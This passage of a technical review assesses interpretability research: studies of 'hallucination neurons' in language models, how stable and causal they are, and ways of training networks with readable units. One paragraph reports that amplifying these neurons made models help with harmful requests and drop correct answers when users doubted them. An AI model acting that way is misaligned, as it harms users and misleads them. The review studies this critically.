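Leavitt and Morcos blame much of the confusion on vague claims. Their example of a very weak claim is that selective neurons are the foundation of how a network functions, which no experiment could refute. Predicting that selective neurons exist is slightly better, but finding some doesn't show that the network uses them. Predicting that removing them will lower accuracy does test this. Their strongest version specifies the feature, the images and the size of the effect. If a network relies on single neurons for curves, removing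 a curve neuron should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to that neuron's selectivity.

They also predict that if the network instead relies on curve directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. This comparison favors directions. A search over all directions for the one that best captures curves will nearly always find one that does so better than any single neuron, because each neuron is itself one of the directions searched. Removing that direction is therefore likely to do some extra damage even if the network relies on single neurons. A fairer test would also remove other directions that account for as much of the layer's activity.

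For fc6.1199, a claim of this kind might be that setting the unit to zero lowers accuracy on new Monarch photographs by at least 10 points, changes accuracy on trucks by less than one point, and lowers Monarch accuracy more than zeroing any one of 100 random units with similar average activity. If Monarch accuracy hardly changed, the researcher would still have to remove the unit together with others that respond to Monarchs before concluding that AlexNet does not use it.

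## Hallucination neurons as a worked validation

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible answer that is false. The text usually contains no warning, so a neuron that became active whenever a model made something up would be a very useful indicator. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucinations in six language models. It also reported that changing these neurons' activations changes how the models behave, and that the neurons predict errors even before a model learns to follow instructions. Several other groups tested parts of these claims in 2026, and the claims held up much better in some tests than in others.

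### From trivia questions to a short list

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They had a model answer each question ten times with some randomness, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly rather than saying it didn't know. GPT-4o then marked only the words that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris."

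Next, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's output at each token. The contribution score, CETT, is

CETT = |*a*| ‖*d*‖ / ‖*y*‖,

where *a* is the neuron's activation, *d* the pattern it writes when its activation is 1, *y* the MLP's whole output, and the double bars stand for length. With an activation of 2, a pattern of length 0.5 and an output of length 20, the score is 0.05. CETT ignores the sign of the activation, so it merges the two meanings that a neuron can have in gated MLPs like these.

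The scores went into a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's average score by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of hallucination. Only the answer words of a wrong response counted as positive examples. The answer words of correct responses were negative examples, and so were all the other words. Training minimised

prediction error + λ Σ |θⱼ|,

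where θⱼ is the weight of neuron *j*. The second part, known as an L1 penalty, makes most weights exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. There were about 35 among the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

The penalty strength, λ, determines how many neurons the classifier uses. The researchers chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy on new answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering TriviaQA accuracy, so if suppressing them later proves harmless on TriviaQA, that is partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

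### Detection, compliance and pre-training

On new trivia answers, half of them wrong, the classifiers were 70 to 84 percent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, accuracy was 66 to 76 percent. The researchers also asked the models about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. Five of the classifiers detected made-up answers with 72 to 97 percent accuracy, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was only 43.1 percent accurate, below the 50.6 percent for random neurons.

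These figures are for weighted sums of neurons, so they don't show that a single H-neuron is readable on its own. The training data also leave it unclear what the neurons respond to. The model answered each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, so anything that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones also distinguishes the two labels. A neuron that responds to obscure names could qualify as an H-neuron even if it has nothing to do with making things up. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help to separate hallucination from question difficulty.

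To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to answer questions with a false premise, accept false information in a prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and help with harmful requests. The increase was not always steady. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often at first and then less often. They conclude that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to give people what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result of it.

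The paper describes no run in which random neurons were scaled in the same way, so it doesn't rule out another explanation. Tripling activations takes neurons outside their usual range, which might damage the model somewhat and make it worse at refusing. The experiment also measured compliance, not how often the models hallucinated on ordinary questions.

Finally, the researchers applied the classifiers to the base models, the versions before instruction training. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. Instruction training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of a typical neuron. These results are good evidence that the predictive signal comes from pre-training, but they would look much the same if the neurons tracked obscure questions, because base models also find those harder.

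### Six domains and one shared format

Gao and colleagues tested their classifiers only on factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, covered six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. In each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they selected neurons for each domain, trained a classifier on them and tested it on all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap was at least 0.16 in every model. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature and that a detector needs new training data for each domain.

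They found no significant causal effect either. In three of the models, setting the selected neurons to zero changed the error rate within a domain by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activations changed it by less.

But only the general-knowledge task required free-text answers. In law and science, the models chose from four or five options. In finance, they labelled sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and in morality and code they chose between two labels. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's profits as positive has made a mistake, but it seems odd to say that it has made something up.

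*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of uncertainty. A wrong label meets that definition, but a task that accepts only a label gives the model no way to express doubt, so every error looks confident. For morality and financial sentiment, the "correct" answer is also a judgement by human annotators.

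Kim and colleagues also propose rewording the question. If any wording produces the correct answer, the model has the relevant knowledge but applied it inconsistently, and if none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. This makes sense for a question such as who wrote a particular novel, but not when there are only two labels to choose from. A model that guesses at random on ten rewordings will then be right at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, so guessing would nearly always be counted as knowledge. It is therefore safer to describe Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers as error detectors, only one of which clearly concerns hallucination.

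The format of the tasks may also explain much of the failure to transfer. The best transfer between domains was from law to science (0.698) and from science to law (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured reasoning, but these were also the only two multiple-choice tasks. If most errors in a two-label task involve the same label, a classifier can succeed by detecting when the model chose that label. The same classifier will do worse than chance on a task where most errors involve the other label. Scores fell below chance in several cases, including an AUROC of 0.210 for a classifier trained on code and tested on moral questions, though that test had only 66 examples.

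Classifiers can also fail to transfer within a single field. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained classifiers on four collections of medical questions. For the model BioMistral, a classifier trained on questions about research abstracts had an AUROC of 0.95 on new questions of that type, but 0.47 on questions from medical licensing exams. Both sets of questions were medical, so a change of domain can't fully explain the drop.

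### Two neurons that do the same job

Even if a set of neurons predicts hallucinations well, other sets may do so equally well. The L1 penalty makes this hard to notice. Suppose two neurons always have the same score, and the best predictions come from giving them a total weight of 2. The L1 penalty is |2| + |0| = 2 if one neuron gets all the weight and |1| + |1| = 2 if they share it equally, so dropping one neuron doesn't increase the penalty. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so it is lower when both neurons are kept.

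Real neurons may be similar but are not identical, so an L1 penalty tends to keep whichever one fits the sample slightly better. In *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025) describe the choice between two highly correlated variables as essentially random. They also cite a theorem by Faletto and Bien about two highly correlated, equally important variables and a less important one unrelated to them. Repeating the selection on many random subsets of a large dataset picks each of the important variables about half the time and the less important one nearly always. A neuron can therefore be selected more consistently than one that matters more.

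In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) turned this concern into five diagnostics. They repeated the selection of H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. The classifiers used only two to nine neurons each and had AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97. Cavus and colleagues say some of their results exceed the original ones, but they compare two different measures, an AUROC's distance from 0.5 and a difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons.

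They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that declined to answer ten times would go into the hallucinated group. Kim and colleagues found that existing detection methods flag expressions of uncertainty more readily than confident errors. The AUROC of 0.97 on BioASQ may therefore come partly from recognising refusals.

### Correlation, stability and ranking

The first three diagnostics test for signs that the selection could easily have returned other neurons. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B.

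| Diagnostic | Warning threshold | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-neurons with a close substitute | over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Jaccard overlap between repeated selections | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| H-neurons also at the top of the L2 ranking | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 H-neurons, 19 had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose scores correlated with the H-neuron's above 0.7 or below −0.7. Part of the correlation may come from CETT itself, because all the neurons in a layer share a denominator, so their scores shrink together when the MLP's output grows. It would help to know how many random neurons also have a close substitute. If most do, we learn little about H-neurons in particular, but the result would still be a reason not to treat the selected ones as unique.

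For the second diagnostic, the researchers repeated the selection five times on resampled versions of the training data and compared the resulting lists using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one list contains neurons 1 to 4 and another contains neurons 3 to 6, they share two of six neurons, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure is strict, since two lists of ten must share nine neurons to score above 0.7. An overlap of 0.45 means that two lists of ten share about six.

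That is far better than chance, since two random lists of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. But about four in ten of the listed neurons would change with a different sample. The BioASQ result is too close to the threshold to tell from five resamples whether it passes. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average overlap, 0.467, when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds.

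The third diagnostic compares the L1 selection with the ranking from an L2 classifier. For TriviaQA, only one of the ten neurons with the largest L2 weights was among the ten H-neurons. Low agreement is expected when neurons have many substitutes. If ten nearly identical neurons carry a strong signal, L2 gives each about a tenth of the weight, and all ten may rank below a single neuron with a weaker but unique signal. This diagnostic therefore overlaps a good deal with the first, so failing both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

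### Random neurons that detect errors too

Vankadaru and colleagues found many more substitutes for the selected neurons. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each separated correct from incorrect medical answers, then trained classifiers on groups of different sizes. The best neurons beat random ones mainly in groups smaller than about 50. With about 300 neurons, random groups did as well as selected ones. The ranking also depended heavily on the measure used. When they replaced CETT with the activation straight after the nonlinear function, only one to four of the top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50, depending on the model, but detection was almost as good.

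Some of this signal reflects differences between the question collections rather than hallucination. The researchers combined four collections with very different error rates, and even a few hundred random neurons can be expected to tell an exam question from a research abstract. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74 percent of the licensing exam questions wrong but under 5 percent of the automatically generated questions about research abstracts. Someone who knew only which collection each question came from could rank Meditron's answers with an AUROC of about 0.77, close to the classifier's 0.80. On the licensing exam alone, the classifier's AUROC was 0.58.

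Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence. Knowing the collection would give an AUROC of only about 0.67, while the classifier reached 0.863 with selected neurons and 0.859 with 500 random ones. In that model, at least, many different groups of neurons seem to carry information about errors.

### The causal table

The fourth diagnostic compares interventions on H-neurons with the same interventions on random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table shows the share of questions the models answered correctly.

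| Condition | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| H-neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |
| p-value, H-neurons at zero against no change | < 0.001 | 0.026 |

Cavus and colleagues read this as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. The p-values don't support the comparison with random neurons, because they come from a test that compared only the suppressed model with the unchanged one. That test, McNemar's, takes the questions whose result changed between the two models and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other.

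On TriviaQA, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. The difference is one point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8, so a shift of 0.9 isn't unusual. On both datasets, accuracy was lower with H-neurons suppressed than with random neurons suppressed, which is compatible with a small effect specific to H-neurons but doesn't establish one.

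The p-values may also be too small. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions in 500, which is hardly enough for a p-value of 0.026. The test presumably pooled the five runs. On TriviaQA, accuracy varied between runs by 0.003 or 0.004, but new samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about 0.022. The runs therefore probably reused the same questions, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

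The direction of the effect is a bigger problem. If H-neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should reduce wrong answers, but accuracy fell. Doubling them also lowered accuracy. This looks more like mild damage to the model than control over hallucination.

One explanation would reconcile the result with Gao and colleagues' account. If H-neurons make a model more likely to attempt an answer, suppressing them might make it output "I don't know" more often. Accuracy would fall because refusals count as wrong, even if the model made up fewer answers. Checking this would require counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, as Kim and colleagues recommend for all work on hallucination.

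Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected neurons directly with controls on the same questions. Intervening on selected neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on average, and intervening on random neurons changed it by 0.008. The difference was 0.0042 (95 percent confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, targeted changes did not significantly outperform controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could easily have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed none either. The researchers intervened in only one layer, so a change spread across several layers might still work.

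### Overlap across datasets

The last diagnostic tests whether different datasets yield the same neurons. A mean Jaccard overlap at or near zero counts as a warning. In Gemma 3 4B, the ten H-neurons for TriviaQA and the eight for BioASQ had four in common, an overlap of 4/14, or 0.29. TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one in common (0.08), and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, so no neuron appeared on all three lists.

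Cavus and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four neurons shared by the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists. The baseline is random draws from all 348,160 neurons, in which the expected number of shared neurons is 10 × 8/348,160, or about 0.0002. Almost any systematic preference in the selection would produce more overlap than that. For example, if both selections favoured neurons with highly variable scores, they would share some whether or not those neurons had anything to do with hallucination. A better comparison would be a list selected in the same way for an unrelated property, such as the length of the answer.

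However, an overlap of 0.29 is not as low as it looks, because repeated selections on TriviaQA alone overlapped by only 0.47. Two datasets with the same underlying signal would be unlikely to overlap much more than that. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. It is a reasonable candidate for a closer look, although MedGemma is a further-trained version of Gemma and not an independent model. Nobody has yet reported ablating this neuron alone.

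The classifiers transferred better than the lists did. All six transfers between the three datasets beat chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the two lists shared no neurons. This suggests that different neurons carry much of the same information. It also makes domain differences a less convincing explanation for Vaddi and Vaddi's result, since BioASQ is biomedical and the other two datasets are general. But the thresholds did not transfer. The classifier trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, yet its balanced accuracy there, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 0.502, no better than guessing. Anyone using it to flag wrong answers would have to set a new threshold for each kind of question.

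### Neurons for fake references

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, applied similar methods to a more specific problem, the invented references that language models often produce. They looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that predict errors in a reference's title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) or DOI (a standard identifier for publications). Each of these fields can be checked against a database.

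Their selection method takes more account of correlated neurons. It uses an elastic net, which adds a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty and so makes similar neurons more likely to be kept together. They ran it on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.77 million, and none when they shuffled the labels. The result is therefore unlikely to be noise, but it could be incomplete. In Faletto and Bien's example, which uses a pure L1 penalty, each of the two important variables is selected in only about half the runs, so a 60 percent cut-off would discard both. The L2 penalty reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

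Chen and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by 0 or 4 and had the model generate about 100 references in each condition. The table shows the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct.

| Field | No change | Field's neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Field's neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
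| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

This is more encouraging than the results for H-neurons, because suppression raised accuracy on titles and authors by more than 6 points. With 100 references, though, that is six or seven references. Accuracy on years and venues fell, and the average improvement over the five fields is about one point. The advantage over random neurons is larger, mostly because removing random neurons lowered accuracy so much. Its p-value was 0.062, the lowest the test could produce with four usable fields, so a stronger conclusion would require more fields or a test on individual references.

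When the researchers amplified the neurons for each field, accuracy in that field fell, which they consider their clearest causal evidence. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and the effect was not limited to the targeted field. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 also reduced accuracy on authors from 17.5 percent to zero and on DOIs from 54.6 to 2.4 percent. The model still produced well-formed references, so it had not broken down completely, but the amplification seems to have impaired much more than its recall of titles.

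### A verdict on each claim

The detection claim is the best supported. In several models, a few dozen neurons or fewer together predict wrong answers to factual questions better than the same number of random neurons, and the result holds on related datasets. The evidence doesn't show that any single neuron is a readable sign of hallucination, or that the neurons respond to making things up rather than to obscure questions. False alarms are also common. When Vankadaru and colleagues set their classifier for Llama 3.1 8B to catch 90 percent of wrong answers, only 41 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong.

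No one has yet shown whether the models use these neurons when they hallucinate. Cavus and colleagues found an effect on accuracy but did not compare it with the effect of random neurons, and the two studies with better comparisons found no significant effect on factual errors. These experiments could have missed a small effect.

The results of using H-neurons to control a model depend on the behaviour. Gao and colleagues have suggestive evidence that amplifying H-neurons makes models more compliant, and a comparison with random neurons could strengthen that evidence considerably. Nobody has shown that turning H-neurons down reliably makes a model's answers more truthful. Chen and colleagues came closest, using a small sample involving titles and authors.

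The localisation claim fails because most H-neurons have close substitutes, a good part of the list changes with a new sample of the same data, and classifiers with no neurons in common can detect many of the same errors.

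## Training a model to have readable units

Researchers can train a network to have readable units instead of searching for them in a finished network. They have done this with labels, activation functions, sparse weights and units that have a logical form. Such constraints can reduce accuracy, as Leavitt and Morcos found when they increased class selectivity.

### Concept bottlenecks

The most direct approach is to decide in advance what each unit should represent. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form

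ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns an X-ray into a short list of concept values, such as whether bone spurs are present, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from that list alone. Their error on the final task was comparable to that of standard networks. A doctor who disagrees with the value for bone spurs can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

The image can affect the prediction only through these units, so we know without an ablation that the network relies on them as a group. The main drawback, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes, is that the training data must include labels for every concept. Labeling may be practical for a clinic with a checklist, but it rules out concepts nobody has thought of.

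The units can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose the bone-spur unit has a value of 0.9 for patients with bone spurs from one hospital and 0.8 for those from another. Both values count as "present", so the unit seems perfectly accurate, but f can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) studies this problem, which is known as leakage. Ordinary training requires only that the concept be predictable from its unit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that also requires the unit's value to be predictable from the concept, which would discourage the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

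*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) applied interpretability methods to trained concept bottleneck models and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A unit named in advance therefore needs the same tests as one found by searching.

### Softmax linear units

Another approach encourages a network to give each concept its own neuron, without specifying the concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLPs with

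SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons. In a layer with four neurons and the inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1, the softmax gives the first neuron a weight of 0.87 and the others about 0.04. The outputs are then 3.48 and three values of about 0.04. If all four inputs are 4, each output is only 1. A concept that uses one neuron passes through nearly intact, while each neuron's share of an evenly spread concept shrinks by three quarters, so training has a reason to prefer the single neuron.

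In randomized and blinded tests, substantially more neurons appeared interpretable on quick inspection, with little or no loss in performance. However, Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the change hid other features. One possible reason is that the formula leaves small outputs nonzero, so later layers can scale them up again. A concept could therefore be represented by activations too weak to appear among any neuron's top examples. The share of readable neurons could then rise while the rest of the layer became harder to read.

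### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between units instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many channels.

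The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was set to its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

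The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Only some of the circuit's nodes responded to just one thing across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket detector over all the preceding tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. But two in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the circuit should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

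*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

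They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. This result is preliminary, but the method could give people a readable model without replacing the one they use.

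### "A and B" or "A and not B"

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives each unit a logical form. In place of an ordinary neuron, the MLP (also called the feed-forward layer) computes two operands between 0 and 1,

A = sigmoid(w_A · x) and B = sigmoid(w_B · x),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It then combines them in two ways:

A × B, read as "A and B",

A × (1 − B), read as "A and not B".

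Suppose A responds to butterflies and B to snow. For a butterfly in the snow, A might be 0.9 and B 0.8, so the two results are 0.72 and 0.18. Without the snow, B might be 0.1, and the results are 0.09 and 0.81. Oskin uses the same operations for the values that attention heads carry from one token to another.

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) restricts what a unit detects but not what it outputs. The paper describes an earlier attempt to do the reverse by tying each head's output to the vocabulary. The heads learned to reproduce overall word frequencies, which requires only a constant output, and stopped responding to the text.

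An operand can still hover around 0.5 and be hard to read, so Oskin adds two penalties to the training objective:

sparsity = 0.001 × Σ |v|,

crispness = 0.003 × Σ v(1 − v),

where v is the value of an operand. The first pushes every value towards 0. The second pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

The two penalties can work badly together. "A and B" is active only when both operands are high, which is already rare, and pushing both operands towards 0 makes it rarer. In the attention heads, under 1 percent of operand values exceeded 0.9 when Oskin used both penalties, compared with 12 to 19 percent with crispness alone.

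### A detector and a dead unit with the same score

Oskin calls an operand crisp if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and contextual if its variance across tokens is at least 0.003. In a model made entirely of these units, the crispness penalty left only 2 percent of MLP operands both crisp and contextual. Most of the others were stuck near 0 or 1 whatever the input.

A short derivation shows why the penalty allows this. Let μ be the mean of v. The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] = μ² + variance, and therefore

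E[v(1 − v)] = μ − E[v²] = μ(1 − μ) − variance.

The table applies this to four units.

| Unit | Mean | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 on a tenth of inputs, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 1 on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit is a perfectly clean detector and the fourth is dead, but both have a penalty of zero.

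Oskin calls the penalty a "variance-minimizer", which is misleading because variance has a minus sign in the identity. At a fixed mean, more variance lowers the penalty, so among the three units with a mean of 0.1, the one with the most variance has the lowest penalty. Variance can still disappear during training because the mean can change. Suppose a unit that is beginning to detect butterflies has a value of 0.4 for them and 0.1 for everything else. Both values are below 0.5, so the penalty pushes both towards 0. Unless detecting butterflies helps the model predict text enough to counteract this, the unit's value ends up near 0 for every input. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so training can then hardly raise the value again.

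### The variance floor

Oskin's repair is a third penalty that makes dead units costly. For each operand it is proportional to

ReLU(1 − variance/0.003).

This is 1 for a unit that never changes, 0.5 for a variance of 0.0015, and 0 for a variance of 0.003 or more. An operand that is 1 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.0099, so the floor does not affect detectors that fire this rarely. Oskin applies it from the first training step, since preventing a unit from dying is easier than reviving it.

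The table shows the share of operands that were crisp and contextual, and the perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Lower perplexity is better.

| Training | MLP operands | Attention operands | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crispness penalty, no floor | 2% | 20% | 240 |
| Variance floor added | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| Floor and learned gate | 78% | 50% | 143 |

The gate in the last row lets each unit blend its logical operation with GELU, the conventional model's activation function. A further penalty discourages the use of GELU. No unit switched to GELU entirely, but the logical operation's average weight was only 0.81, so "A and B" is an approximate description of what most units compute.

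The 78 percent figure is also weaker evidence of meaning than it may seem. An operand that is 0 on 60 percent of tokens and 0.12 on the rest is never more than slightly active, but it counts as crisp and contextual because its variance is about 0.0035. The definition does not require an operand to respond to only one kind of thing. The variance floor uses the same threshold as the score, so training directly rewards passing half of the test. Oskin reports that many operands end up just above the threshold, and that the share that passes can swing by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. The average share of values near 0 or 1, about 90 percent, is more stable.

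### Quality at 125 million parameters

All the models in this comparison have 125 million parameters in 12 layers, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Oskin trained each configuration once, on one pass through a collection of web text, and describes the quality as on a par with that of a conventional GELU model of the same size. This seems generous on LAMBADA, where the model with the learned gate got 23.2 percent of the words right with a perplexity of 143, while the GELU baseline in *Legible-by-Construction* got 25.4 percent right with a perplexity of 109. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the two were about equal, at 80.9 and 80.7 percent.

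Part of the difference may be chance, because each model was trained only once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) later trained a GELU baseline eight times with different starting weights and data order, and three runs were clearly worse than the rest.

Logical units were also difficult to train. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which introduced them, reports a small loss in grammar and a need to keep some conventional units for stability. Models in which more than about half of the MLP units were logical eventually broke down in training. In *Through the Looking Glass* (September 2026), Oskin added a training term that specifies which layers the final prediction should form in. All eight models made entirely of logical units then trained successfully, with perplexities of 19.2 to 19.4 on held-out text, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the five successful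 baselines. At least at this scale, the loss in quality seems small.

### Are the logical operations necessary?

The same paper casts doubt on whether the logical operations make the units readable. Oskin used each unit's weights to predict which of 512 tokens would activate it most, then compared the prediction with the tokens that did. The table shows the agreement after correction for chance, where 0 means no better than guessing.

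| MLP units | Top 8 tokens | Top 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 59% | −10% |
| Sigmoid | 78% | 82% |
| Softplus | 80% | 82% |
| Logical operations | 79% | 83% |

Softplus, like the sigmoid, is smooth and always rises as its input rises. Units with either function did as well as the logical ones, so the pairs of operands don't seem to be necessary. GELU falls before it rises, so raising the input from −2 to −1 lowers the activation from about −0.05 to about −0.16. About 60 percent of the inputs to the GELU units were in the range where the function falls.

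The bottom of this range matters less to someone using a unit as an indicator. All the activations there are between −0.17 and 0, so the reversal affects only inputs that barely change the unit. For someone who reads a unit only at high activations, the relevant gain is probably closer to the rise from 59 to about 79 percent than to the much larger rise for 256 tokens.

A second operand is also not essential for editing a unit to act only on a combination of two tokens. Oskin set one operand of a unit to detect "king" and the other to detect "France", so the "A and B" result was above zero only when both were present. He wrote that a conventional unit could not do this. In September he tried a related edit, in which a unit should promote a chosen word only if one token was current and another had appeared shortly before. It succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts with logical units and in 28 of 90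 with conventional units that had a raised threshold.

Units can be more readable because the model is worse. On a similar measure of agreement, the three failed GELU baselines scored 41 to 49 percent, while the five successful ones scored 34 to 38 percent. Some of the failed models represented much less variety in their inputs, which made their units easier to predict. Any claim that a training method makes units more readable should therefore come with a measure of the model's quality.

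### Detecting without naming

Knowing that a unit switches cleanly on and off doesn't tell us what it represents. To find out, Oskin used the logit lens, which multiplies a unit's output pattern by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores, giving a list of the tokens the unit promotes. A unit counts as decodable if its top tokens belong to a recognizable category. Only 38.7 percent of the MLP units (7,131 of 18,432) were decodable, about half the share that were crisp and contextual (78 percent). In the attention layers, 18 of the 72 heads in the deeper half of the model had a clear reading.

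Part of this gap comes from the logit lens, because middle layers may represent the same content along different directions from the final layer. A tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map learned for each layer. For example, when the model continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", the logit lens shows the relevant units only in the last three layers, but the tuned lens shows a unit that promotes "opposite" in a much earlier layer.

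The decodable share rises to 65.3 percent when a unit counts if either lens gives it a category. This gives each unit two chances to pass, so knowing how often random directions pass the same test would help in interpreting the figure.

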